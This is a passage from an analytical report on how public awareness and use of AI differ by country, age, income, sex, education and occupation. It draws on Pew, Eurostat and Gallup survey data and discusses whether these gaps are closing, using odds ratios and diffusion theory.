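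France may be a similar case, with high awareness but relatively low use. In Pew's survey, only Japan had a larger share of highly aware people. The European Commission's 2026 Eurobarometer, an opinion survey covering all the member states, asked how often people use generative AI. France, Portugal, Greece and Romania were among the countries with lower use or more non-users, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026).

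Use does not follow income closely either. Croatia is considerably poorer than France, yet 33% of people there use generative AI every day in their personal lives, compared with 20% in the EU as a whole, according to MaltaToday's *Malta has EU's highest use of generative AI*. The share is 38% in Malta, 30% in Cyprus and 13% in Portugal. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that around 40% of people across the EU use generative AI at least weekly.

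People's reasons for not using AI also suggest that use is a bad substitute for awareness when comparing European countries. Low use may mean only that people have heard of chatbots and don't want one. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, 64% said they saw no need and 14% said they did not know how to use the tools. Only 9% said they had not known that such tools existed, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed.

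International figures on use also vary with how use is defined. In the third annual Ipsos survey for Google, over half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past twelve months (Ipsos, 2026). Eurostat's figure of 33% is much lower, but it covers only generative tools and a period of three months. The Ipsos surveys also leave out people who are offline.

### Why countries differ

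Internet access is the best-supported explanation for the gap in awareness between rich and poor countries, since near-constant internet users had heard more about AI than other adults in all 25 countries. In Poland, awareness was 68% among near-constant users, 26% among everyone else and 34% nationally, which implies that near-constant users made up about a fifth of adults. If they had made up half, and awareness in each group had stayed the same, national awareness would have been 47%, the same as in the United States.

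That calculation treats time online as the cause of awareness, which is only partly right. People who are online almost constantly tend to be young, and people interested in technology may both spend more time online and read more about AI. Internet access also doesn't explain the result in South Korea, one of the most connected countries, where only 21% had heard a lot about AI.

Education is harder to separate from other factors. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) shows that in most of the countries, people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. But Pew divided "more" from "less" education at upper secondary school in middle-income countries and above it in high-income ones, so the size of the education gap in Kenya cannot be compared with the gap in Germany. Education and access are also linked. In Afrobarometer's interviews,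 85% of people with post-secondary education owned a smartphone, compared with 17% of those with no formal schooling.

Schools seem to teach people little about AI, at least in South Africa, where only 4% of people in the HSRC survey had learned about it through formal education and 2% through work or professional training. Education probably matters there mainly because it leads to better-paid work and better phones and makes reading easier. India is trying to teach AI more directly. The Indian Institute of Technology has a free online course that trains teachers in AI so that they can pass the knowledge on, according to The Conversation.

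The availability of AI products explains less of the difference in awareness between countries than one might expect. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in all 25 countries Pew surveyed, so a lack of access to it cannot explain any of the difference. Danes and Italians can buy much the same products, but Danes are more than twice as likely to use them. Price may matter more than availability. A subscription that is a minor expense for an American is a serious one in Kenya, and so is the mobile data needed to use even a free chatbot.

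Language could affect both what people hear and how they answer. France and Spain differ by 22 points on "a lot" but by only 6 points on having heard anything at all (92% against 86%), so most of the gap comes from how people chose between "a lot" and "a little". The French may really have heard more, or the Spanish wording for "a lot" may imply a larger amount. In Latin America, 24% of people in Argentina and 19% in Mexico answered "a lot", compared with 22% in Portuguese-speaking Brazil, so Spanish speakers there did not give unusually low answers. This is weak evidence against a wording effect because Spanish and Portuguese are so similar. An experiment with bilingual respondents would be a much better test.

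Translation can also cause surveys to understate awareness. A South African who uses a chatbot through a messaging app might not connect it with the interview language's term for "artificial intelligence", and might say they had never heard of AI. The survey would count them as unaware, although they have more experience of AI than many Europeans who have only read about it.

Media coverage is a plausible explanation for the differences among rich countries, but it is the least tested. Paris hosted an international AI summit in February 2025, during Pew's fieldwork, and news about it may have raised the French figure. To find out whether coverage matters in general, researchers would have to compare the number of news items about AI in each country with awareness there. They would also have to include social media, where most South Africans get their information about AI.

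Media coverage probably matters more for public awareness of frontier AI than of AI in general, because people can learn about chatbots by using them but cannot try a model that its developer has withheld.

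## Differences by age, income, sex and occupation

AI awareness differs more between young and old Americans than between the United States and Spain. The most detailed recent figures come from Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, which covered AI in general and chatbots such as ChatGPT. The table gives percentages and leaves out people who did not answer.

| Group | AI: a lot | AI: a little | AI: nothing | Chatbots: a lot | Chatbots: a little | Chatbots: nothing |
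|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48 | 48 | 3 | 44 | 43 | 13 |
| Men | 55 | 43 | 2 | 48 | 41 | 10 |
| Women | 41 | 54 | 4 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| Aged 18–29 | 61 | 36 | 3 | 66 | 29 | 5 |
| Aged 30–49 | 52 | 44 | 3 | 52 | 41 | 7 |
| Aged 50–64 | 43 | 54 | 2 | 35 | 53 | 11 |
| Aged 65 and over | 36 | 58 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Lower income | 44 | 50 | 6 | 36 | 43 | 20 |
| Middle income | 47 | 51 | 2 | 44 | 46 | 10 |
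| Upper income | 60 | 39 | 1 | 59 | 37 | 4 |
| White | 46 | 51 | 3 | 41 | 46 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 47 | 48 | 5 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| Black | 48 | 45 | 6 | 44 | 39 | 17 |
| Asian | 68 | 30 | 3 | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| Republican | 45 | 52 | 3 | 39 | 47 | 13 |
| Democrat | 53 | 44 | 2 | 49 | 40 | 11 |

Pew found a wider age gap in awareness of chatbots than in awareness of AI. Adults under 30 are 25 percentage points more likely than those aged 65 and over to have high awareness of AI, and 46 points more likely to have high awareness of chatbots. In the older group, 30% have heard nothing about chatbots but only 6% have heard nothing about AI, so at least 24% have heard of AI but not of chatbots. Unfamiliarity with the word "chatbot" can't fully explain this, because the question named ChatGPT.

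The chatbot figures may also be the better guide to the age gap in awareness of frontier AI, because some chatbots run on highly capable models. But they are only a rough guide, since older people may follow news about withheld models more closely than younger people do.

The income gap in awareness of AI is mostly between upper-income adults and everyone else. The share of adults with high awareness is 3 percentage points higher in Pew's middle income tier than in its lower tier, and another 13 points higher in the upper tier. The lower tier ends at about $51,900 a year for a household of three and the upper tier starts at about $155,600, after adjusting for local living costs. Awareness of chatbots rises more evenly with income, and a fifth of lower-income adults have never heard of them.

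Men are 14 points more likely than women to report high awareness of AI, and Democrats are 8 points more likely than Republicans. (Each party includes independents who lean towards it.) The margin of error on both differences is about 3 points, so neither is likely to be chance. But 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, and the two parties are only a point apart, so men and Democrats must report more awareness for some reason other than being more likely to have tried a chatbot. They may read more about AI, or they may be more willing to describe the same amount of reading as "a lot". More frequent use could account for part of men's lead, since 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women.

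Similar shares of White, Hispanic and Black adults have high awareness of AI, but the share among Asian adults is about 20 points higher. Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, and notes that its Asian figures represent only English speakers. If Asian Americans who speak little English have heard less about AI, the true gap is smaller. Pew sampled extra Asian adults, but the results for the 554 it reached still have a margin of error of 5.6 points.

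The 2026 table does not cover education. In the June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 60% of adults with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less.

### Age and sex in other countries

In almost every country in Pew's 25-country survey, Poushter and colleagues found a gap in high awareness of AI of at least ten points between adults under 35 and those aged 50 and over. The gap in Japan is 38 points. Pew's 2026 table uses different age bands for the United States, but it implies a gap of roughly 19 points between the same two age groups. Among people aged 50 and over, high awareness is about 40% in the United States and 39% in Japan, so Japan's overall lead comes from its young people.

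Men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI in only about half of the countries. The gap was unusually large in Hungary, where 49% of men and 27% of women had heard a lot. A typical national sample had about 1,180 people, so a gap of less than about six points could easily have gone undetected in the other half. Even so, because the gap ranges from nearly nothing to 22 points, it probably has more to do with local jobs, education and media than with any general difference between men and women.

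### What use at work can show

Surveys of workers nearly always ask whether people use AI in their jobs, not how much they have heard about it. The share who use AI is a minimum for the share who have heard of it, since users must have heard of it. Non-use says much less about awareness, because many non-users, as in Europe, have heard of AI and see no need for it. Among American adults who don't use chatbots, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use them was. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists* (Ford and Ford, 2026), an analysis of Census Bureau data, found that 32% of 2,062 non-users had actively opted out, so they must have heard of AI.

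Using AI is also an uncertain sign of knowing about it. A study by Wang, Zhou and Liu used a 2022 Pew survey in which 10,087 Americans tried to identify everyday technologies that rely on AI. According to Taylor & Francis, the study's publisher, feeling informed about AI predicted success better than using AI did. Ford and Ford call the findings questionable because the study treated ranked answers as evenly spaced numbers, but they think the direction of the results may be right. The survey also predates the common use of chatbots.

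Estimates of the share of American workers who use AI vary between surveys. Pew found in February 2026 that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a two-year study by Gallup and two partners in which 54% had not used AI at work, so at most 46% had. Gallup's regular tracking survey found 53% in August. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports 55%, from a March survey that asked about 11 separate tasks and gave voice recognition as an example of AI. Pew's figure is probably the lowest because it covers only chatbots.

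Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that one in five American employees surveyed by Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 did not know whether their employer had adopted AI. In the same survey, 52% of employees used AI in their jobs. Half of those users wrote and edited with it, but only 16% used it for help with coding, which might show them how capable the best systems are. These coding users make up about 8% of all employees, and many of them may use ordinary models rather than the best ones.

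### Occupation, industry and seniority

The largest recent source on occupations, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), follows 33,743 American workers in Gallup's randomly recruited panel from 2023 to early 2026, with roughly 10,000 answering the AI questions each quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, about 57% of people in computing and mathematical jobs used AI at least a few times a week. The share was about 44% in business and finance, and between 28% and 35% in education, law, the arts, and the natural and social sciences. It was below 15% in transport and personal care. Gallup told respondents that AI means a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, which covers a lot of software that is not frontier AI.

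By August, 16% of all employees used AI daily, according to Gallup. The share was highest in technology (44%), followed by finance (29%) and professional services (24%). It was at most 17% in each of the other seven industries.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, track only generative AI but count any use of it for work. They found that 72% of managers and 60% of people in business and financial occupations used it in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Figures for smaller occupations can be very unreliable. In personal care and services, the share was 22% at the end of 2025, 37% in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the second. Carers and hairdressers are unlikely to have taken up AI in such numbers and dropped it again within six months, so the 37% is probably a fluke of a small sample. The respondents also come from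 a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample of the population (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*).

AI use varies with seniority as well as occupation. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. In a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 employees, 67% of leaders and 46% of ordinary employees used AI frequently in organisations that provide AI tools. Leaders were about 1.5 times as likely as ordinary employees to use AI frequently in those organisations, compared with about twice as likely in the workforce as a whole, so access seems to explain part of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the work itself, because leaders spend more of their time writing and planning.

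The evidence on teachers, doctors and civil servants is thinner, because Gallup usually groups people by industry, not profession. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that at the end of 2025, 56% of people working in schools used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, as did between 41% and 43% of those in healthcare and in government or public policy. The survey covered 22,368 workers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. The healthcare figure includes receptionists and hospital cleaners, so it is weak evidence of how many doctors use AI.

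Civil servants matter more than most workers for oversight because they draft rules and advise the people who vote on them. They do not appear to use AI much less than private-sector workers. Makridis found that roughly a quarter of federal, state and local government workers used it frequently in early 2026, compared with about 29% of private-sector workers. State and local workers were the most likely to use it occasionally. These figures do not show whether civil servants who use AI have heard that developers are holding back stronger models.

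### Which gaps remain among otherwise similar people

A gap in AI awareness between occupations can reflect differences in education. In Pew's 2025 survey, 60% of people with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of people with no more than a high school education. Suppose these rates hold in every occupation. In a law firm where 80% of the staff have postgraduate degrees and the rest left education after high school, about 56% would have heard a lot (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 38). In a warehouse where 5% have postgraduate degrees and the rest left after high school, about 39% would have. A survey would find a gap of more than 16 points between the two workplaces, even though staff with the same education would be equally likely to have heard a lot in either one.

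Researchers separate such effects with regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others stay the same. Ford and Ford did this for AI use with answers from 7,209 American adults. Their model has the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *p* is the probability that someone in the household has used AI in the past two months. Each *x* is 1 if the respondent has a trait, such as a graduate degree, and 0 if not, and each *b* measures how strongly that trait goes with use. To express a result in percentage points, they predict the probability of use for every respondent with the trait and without it, leaving everything else unchanged, and average the difference. The model includes age, income, education, sex, race, telework and whether people live in a metropolitan area.

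| Comparison | Raw gap in AI use (points) | Gap with other traits held constant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree over no college | 38 | 26 |
| Income of $150,000 or more over lowest income | 37 | 21 |
| Aged 18–29 over aged 70 and over | 31 | 33 |
| Teleworkers over other people | 28 | 13 |
| Asian over White | 21 | 10 |
| Men over women | 8 | 5 |

Telework is the model's closest measure of occupation, since people who can work from home mostly have desk jobs. Teleworkers' lead shrinks by more than half when Ford and Ford compare people of similar age, education and income. The gaps by education and income shrink too but remain large.

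The age gap does not shrink in the model, and for people in their thirties it grows from 8 points behind the youngest group to 15. People in their thirties are more likely to have a degree and a good salary, both of which go with more use of AI, so the raw figures understate their gap with the youngest group. Some of the gap at older ages may come from retirement, which the model does not include. Among people who still work, age seems to matter much less. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 34% of workers under 50 used AI for writing at work, compared with 29% of older workers.

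Internet use is harder to hold constant. Ford and Ford analysed a survey that the Census Bureau ran online, so every respondent had some internet access, but their model does not distinguish a person who is online all day from one who checks email twice a week. Poushter and colleagues' finding about near-constant internet users comes from a comparison that does not adjust for age or education.

All of these results are about use. On awareness, Pew Research Center reports that Asian adults still lead after adjusting for sex, age, income and education, but it gives no adjusted figures for the other groups. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 965 American adults and found that education predicted how much they knew. None of these studies compares awareness across occupations while holding education constant.

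Occupation probably has some effect of its own, because workplaces differ in how much they expose people to AI. Makridis found that, with demographic traits held constant, workers who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 points more likely to use AI frequently than those who did not. The strategy may not cause all of that difference, because enthusiastic users may pay more attention to such strategies. Individual habits matter too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and that measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half of the variation in use between workers.

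Unadjusted gaps are sometimes the ones that matter for oversight. If the people who write to a regulator are mostly graduates with desk jobs, the regulator hears too little from warehouse workers, whether the cause is their jobs or their schooling. Adjusted gaps are more useful for choosing a remedy. To teach warehouse workers more about AI, a public body could go through employers if work were the main cause, but adult education or television would work better if the main cause were schooling.

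### Young, aware and pessimistic

In Pew's 2026 survey, adults under 30 had heard more about AI than any other age group but were also the most negative about it, so hearing more about AI does not always go with a more positive view of it. The table compares their views with those of some other groups on how AI will affect society over the next 20 years. It leaves out people who expected equal amounts of good and harm.

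| Group | Heard a lot about AI | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 61% | 14% | 48% | 8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 36% | 15% | 35% | 21% |
| Upper income | 60% | 23% | 33% | 8% |
| Lower income | 44% | 14% | 40% | 19% |
| Asian | 68% | 30% | 24% | 8% |

Young adults and upper-income adults are almost equally aware of AI, but young adults are 15 points more likely to expect it to have a negative effect. Asian adults have heard the most of any group in Pew's table and are the only one of these five groups in which optimists outnumber pessimists. Only 8% of each of these three groups are unsure.

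Concern about their careers may explain some of young people's pessimism, since most of their working lives are ahead of them. Among AI users in the data that Ford and Ford analysed, people in their fifties were 14 points less likely than those under 30 to worry about AI's impact on their career, and people aged 70 and over were 25 points less likely, with other traits held constant. Such worry may also raise awareness, as when a student follows news about AI because she fears it will take the job she is training for.

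Older Americans are 13 points less likely than the young to expect a negative effect from AI and 13 points more likely to be unsure, but they are no more optimistic. If those who are unsure heard more about AI, many might become as pessimistic as people in their twenties, or as hopeful as well-off Americans. An official who mistook older Americans' low awareness for fear and ran a campaign to reassure them could be addressing a fear that is more common among the people who know most about AI.

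## Whether the gaps are closing

Nearly every American adult has now heard something about AI, and the share who have heard a lot has almost doubled in just over three years. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) tracks this awareness across five surveys.

| Survey | A lot | A little | At least a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| Summer 2023 | 33% | 56% | 90% |
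| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 94% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 95% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 96% |

High awareness rose by 7 percentage points between each of the first four surveys and then by only 1. The last interval was just eight months, but at the pace of the previous ten months, high awareness would have reached 52% or 53%. Growth may have slowed, or the change in Pew's wording may have hidden some of it. People may also have to read more about AI before it feels like a lot, now that AI is in the news every day.

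An average can rise while every group moves in step, while the slower groups catch up, or while the best informed pull further ahead.

### What counts as closing

A gap between two groups is closing if it is smaller in a later survey than in an earlier one that used the same question and sampled the same kinds of people, and if the change is larger than chance would explain. An analyst has to choose which answer counts as "aware" and how to measure the difference between the groups, and either choice can change the result.

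The size of the age gap in chatbot awareness depends on the threshold used. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 46 points. The gap was 25 points for having heard at least a little, with 95% of the younger group and 70% of the older group meeting that threshold.

Measured by the odds ratio instead, the gap between the two age groups is about the same for "a lot" as for "at least a little". The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. For "a lot", the odds are 66/34, or 1.94, in the younger group and 20/80, or 0.25, in the older one, so the odds ratio is about 7.8. For "at least a little", the odds are 95/5 in the younger group and 70/30 in the older one, so the ratio is about 8.1.

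The gap in percentage points is smaller at the lower threshold because the younger group has almost no room left above 95%. This ceiling effect also occurs over time as awareness spreads. The next table holds the odds ratio at 8 and shows how the gap in points changes as both groups become more aware.

| Slower group aware | Faster group aware | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 26% | 74% | 48 |
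| 50% | 89% | 39 |
| 80% | 97% | 17 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The gap widens and then nearly disappears, although the odds ratio never changes. A pollster would report a growing divide from the first two rows alone but a closing one from only the last two.

The better measure depends on the question. If 99% of one group and 95% of another have heard of AI, the four-point gap hardly affects who can take part in a debate about it, whatever the odds ratio. The odds ratio is more useful for judging whether the group with lower awareness is catching up or the other group is simply too close to 100% to rise much further. However, it becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. In 2026, 2% of men and 4% of women had heard nothing about AI, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0, but because Pew rounds its percentages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.1.

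### Which American gaps have narrowed

The earliest figures come from *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), which reports a survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table compares these figures with Pew's 2026 survey, except for education, where the later figures come from June 2025. The odds ratios are calculated from Pew's rounded percentages.

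| Groups compared | Gap in "a lot" (points) | Odds ratio | Gap in "at least a little" (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over women | 20 → 14 | 2.9 → 1.8 | 11 → 2 | 2.5 → 2.0 |
| Aged 18–29 over 65 and over | 14 → 25 | 2.1 → 2.8 | 8 → 3 | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| Upper over lower income | 17 → 16 | 2.3 → 1.9 | 21 → 5 | 8.0 → 6.3 |
| Postgraduate degree over high school or less | 18 → 22 | 2.5 → 2.4 | 22 → 9 | 8.4 → unclear |

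All four gaps in the share of people who have heard at least a little about AI have shrunk in percentage points, mostly because the leading groups were already near 100%. The income gap fell from 21 points to 5, but its odds ratio may not have fallen, since rounding alone means the 2026 ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 14. The later odds ratio for education can't be calculated, because practically no one with a postgraduate degree had still heard nothing about AI.

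The share of people who have heard a lot about AI is a better test, since no group is close to 100%. On this measure, only the gap between men and women has clearly narrowed. The share rose from 17% to 41% among women and from 37% to 55% among men. The gap therefore shrank by 6 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 4 points, and the odds ratio also fell.

The age gap widened from 14 points in 2022 to 25 in 2026. Pew Research Center found a gap of 30 points in June 2025, but the margin of error on a change between two such gaps is about 7 points, so the later fall may be due to chance, while the rise since 2022 is too large to be. The ratio between the groups stayed about the same, however, with the younger group about 1.7 times as likely as the older group to have heard a lot about AI in both 2022 and 2026.

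There is no good evidence that the income and education gaps in high awareness have narrowed or widened. The income gap changed by 1 point. The education gap grew by 4 points, which could easily be chance.

The income gap in awareness of chatbots is harder to track because Pew changed its question. In March 2023, it asked only about ChatGPT, and TechSpot reports that 55% of people in lower-income households and 24% in upper-income ones had heard nothing about it. By 2026, 20% of lower-income adults and 4% of upper-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots. The gap fell from 31 points to 16, but the odds of having heard nothing went from 3.9 times as high for lower-income people to 6.0 times as high. The new question and small numbers could explain that rise, but there is no sign in these figures that lower-income people were catching up, except that upper-income awareness had less room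 left to grow.

Comparing just two surveys can also mislead. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Americans who had heard nothing about ChatGPT fell from 42% in March 2023 to 27% in July 2023, rose to 34% in February 2024 and fell to 20% in early 2025. An analyst who compared only the July 2023 and February 2024 surveys would have found awareness shrinking. The rise must reflect differences between the samples, or people forgetting that they had heard of ChatGPT.

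### Men and women use chatbots equally, but young and old do not

The clearest case of a gap closing is between men's and women's use of chatbots. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used one. By 2026, Park reports, the figures were 50% and 47%. Women's use grew faster, and neither group was near a ceiling.

Men still lead in high awareness and in daily use, though part of their lead in awareness may arise because they are more willing to claim familiarity. When Kennedy and colleagues tested people on everyday uses of AI, women were more likely than men to answer "not sure" on all six questions. Researchers had already found the same pattern in tests of scientific and political knowledge. This tendency could make women's awareness look lower than it is, but it can't easily explain the gap in daily use.

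Whether the age gap is closing also depends on the measure. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 chatbot use rose from 55% to 66% among adults under 30 and from 12% to 23% among those aged 65 and over. Both groups gained 11 points, so the gap stayed at 43 points. The odds ratio fell from about 9.0 to 6.5 because the older group's share nearly doubled. People aged 30 to 49 have almost caught up with adults under 30, trailing them by 14 points in 2024 and 5 points in 2026.

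All these comparisons of use need some caution because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one. A person who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The new wording probably makes the growth in use look smaller than it was.

### Evidence from other countries

The British government's tracker survey gives a clear example of a ceiling effect. It compares an online sample with a phone sample of people who rarely use digital technology. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the two in having heard of AI fell from 24 percentage points to 11, but the odds ratio barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.2. By 2024, 96% of the online sample had heard of AI, which left little room for further increase. The phone sample is small, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But measured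 by odds, awareness seems to have grown at about the same pace among people with the least digital experience as among everyone else.

In South Africa, the gap in generative AI use between people who are online and people who are offline has probably grown. Use among those online rose by 25 percentage points between the 2023 Ipsos poll for Google and the latest one. People offline can hardly have used these tools in either year, so the gap must have widened by about as much. But mobile internet is spreading, so the number of people offline can fall even as the gap grows.

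The same applies to gaps between countries. Lippert reports that awareness has grown internationally, but only figures for each country in both years can show whether Kenya is catching up with Japan. Even if it is, awareness in Kenya would have to rise a lot before a ceiling effect could narrow the gap. In Kenya, 12% of people are highly aware, and at that level a constant odds ratio makes the gap in percentage points grow as awareness rises.

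### Two theories of who catches up

Long before chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether gaps in public knowledge close. Philip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970). They argued that when the media cover a subject more heavily, people of higher social status, measured mainly by education, learn about it faster than others, so the gap grows even if everyone becomes better informed. Better-educated people tend to read more easily, know more already and have more friends who discuss the news.

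Diffusion theory, which the American sociologist Everett Rogers set out in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), offers more hope for late groups. A new idea or product spreads slowly at first, then quickly as people copy one another, then slowly again when few are left to reach, so the share of people who have adopted it follows an S-shaped curve over time. Groups that start later follow much the same curve and catch up as adoption in the early groups levels off.

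Both theories predict that gaps in points will grow at first, so the widening age gap in high awareness can't decide between them. The odds ratio can do better. A common formula for an S-shaped curve is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀),

where *p* is the share of a group who are aware at time *t*, *r* is the speed at which awareness spreads, and *t*₀ is the time when it reaches half the group. Suppose two groups have the same speed, but one is *d* years behind. The difference between their log odds is then *rd* at every moment, so the odds ratio stays at e^(*rd*). If the better educated really learn faster, they have a larger *r*, and the odds ratio grows. If the late group is faster, it shrinks.

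The longest series suited to this test measures ChatGPT use by age. Park and McClain (2026) give the percentages in *Appendix*, and the gaps and odds ratios can be calculated from them.

| Year | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 | 11.8 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 | 11.8 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 61% | 19% | 42 | 6.7 |

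From 2023 to 2025 the gap grew by 19 points while the odds ratio stayed at about 12, as diffusion theory predicts for two groups that follow the same curve at different times. The young group's odds multiplied by 2.8 in those 19 months. At that rate, a 12-fold difference in odds is a lag of about 46 months.

The odds ratio almost halved in 2026, mostly because young people's use of ChatGPT levelled off far below 100%, not because older people took it up faster. If both groups had continued at their earlier pace, about 17% of older adults and 72% of younger ones would have used ChatGPT by February 2026. The actual figures were 19% and 61%. The new question wording may account for some of the younger group's shortfall, since young people are probably the most likely to have tried ChatGPT once and dropped it. Others may have moved to rival chatbots or never wanted one.

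The knowledge gap hypothesis of Tichenor and colleagues, however, concerns socioeconomic status rather than age. The odds ratio for high awareness of AI by education was 2.5 in 2022 and 2.4 in 2025, despite the largest surge of news coverage AI had ever had. The ratio by income fell slightly. Both results fit diffusion theory better than the knowledge gap hypothesis, but each comparison rests on only two surveys, so a modest change in either direction could have gone undetected.

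The main weakness of this test is that it measures awareness, while the hypothesis is about knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to identify the use of AI in six everyday settings, such as spam filters and music recommendations. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school education. This 39-point gap is more than twice the 18-point gap in high awareness in the same survey. Awareness is still related to knowledge, since 47% of those who had heard a lot about AI got every question right, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing. But the published results of Pew's 2026 survey include no such quiz, so knowledge may have grown more unequal while awareness has not.

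### The moving target

Even if everyone eventually hears about AI, the systems that matter most for oversight keep changing. Awareness of each new system or discovery starts near zero and has to spread again. Some groups may have only just learned about chatbots when the important news is about agents, or about a model that its developer has withheld. Awareness of AI in general can therefore even out while knowledge of the newest systems becomes more unequal.

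Older Americans were nearly four years behind young ones in taking up ChatGPT, and a frontier model can become ordinary in half that time. If knowledge of frontier systems spread with the same lag, most older people would learn about each one after it had stopped being a frontier system. But awareness can spread much faster than use, because a person can hear about a withheld model from a single television report but has to see some point in a chatbot before using it.

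Pew's 2026 figures are consistent with the moving-target idea but don't prove it. Young and old differ by only 3 points in whether they have heard anything about AI, but by 25 points for chatbots, a newer and narrower subject. Similarly, equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, the oldest of the popular chatbots, but more men than women use Gemini (29% against 20%), Grok (11% against 4%) and Claude (9% against 4%), which came later. Meta AI also came later, yet 15% of women and 13% of men use it, probably because Meta built it into apps people already had, such as Facebook and WhatsApp. New systems therefore don't have to produce new gaps if people come across them without looking for them.

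Early gaps are also easy to overlook, because percentage-point differences are small when few people in any group use or know about something, just as they are when nearly everyone does. Only 10% of adults under 30 and 1% of those aged 65 and over use Claude. The gap is 9 points, but the odds ratio is about 11, larger than for chatbots as a whole. Knowledge of a withheld frontier model might be rarer still. If 4% of graduates and 0.5% of other people could describe one, the 3.5-point gap would seem reassuringly small, even though graduates would be eight times as likely to know.

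Another argument is that later gaps should be smaller. People who already know what a chatbot is can make sense of a story about a stronger one, and far fewer people could do so in 2022. On this view, the public starts out better informed each time, so the lag keeps shrinking.

A repeated survey question could settle whether the gaps are closing, but it can't name the same product each time, since no product stays new for long. The pollster would instead need a fixed rule for choosing the product. For example, a survey could ask every six months about the latest model that a leading developer had announced but not released to the public, always two months after the announcement. It would then ask a factual question about that model, ask again about the models from earlier rounds, and record each person's age, income and education.

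If diffusion theory is right, the gap for any one model should eventually close as the news gets older. The moving-target problem exists if the gap two months after an announcement is at least as wide in each new survey round, even as the gaps for older models close. If the two-month gap shrinks from round to round, the public is catching up with the frontier itself. The survey would have to be large because so few people may know the answer. Pew's 2022 sample, which included about 2,500 people with postgraduate degrees and 2,000 with a high school education or less, would be big enough to detect a difference between 4% and 0.5%.

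## Whether poorly informed opinion can guide policy

More than half of the Americans Verasight polled in June 2026 did not know enough about a dispute between their government and Anthropic to take a side. The argument's third premise is that people in that position cannot form or voice views that guide policy well. Political scientists have disputed the general version of this claim for a century, mostly with evidence from elections and familiar policies such as insurance.

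### Why ignorance might matter

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of the world because the real one is too large and distant for anyone to know firsthand. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he added that no citizen can be competent in every public matter, so the informed public on which democratic theory relies does not exist. He thought most people come to an issue late and can do little more than back or oppose the insiders handling it. Lippmann's account applies well to a withheld AI model, since almost nobody outside the company can examine it.

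The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why ignorance can be rational. Suppose a good law on AI would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and the chance that her vote decides the matter is one in ten million. Her expected gain from voting the right way is a hundredth of a cent, which is too little to justify spending an evening reading about the law. Downs added that people learn most about policies that affect how they earn their living, which gives producers more influence than consumers. On this reasoning, an office worker has good reason to learn to use a chatbot but almost none to learn how governments test withheld models, while an AI company's lobbyist has strong reason to learn about that testing. Nearly everyone could then be aware of AI while only people with money at stake understood frontier AI policy.

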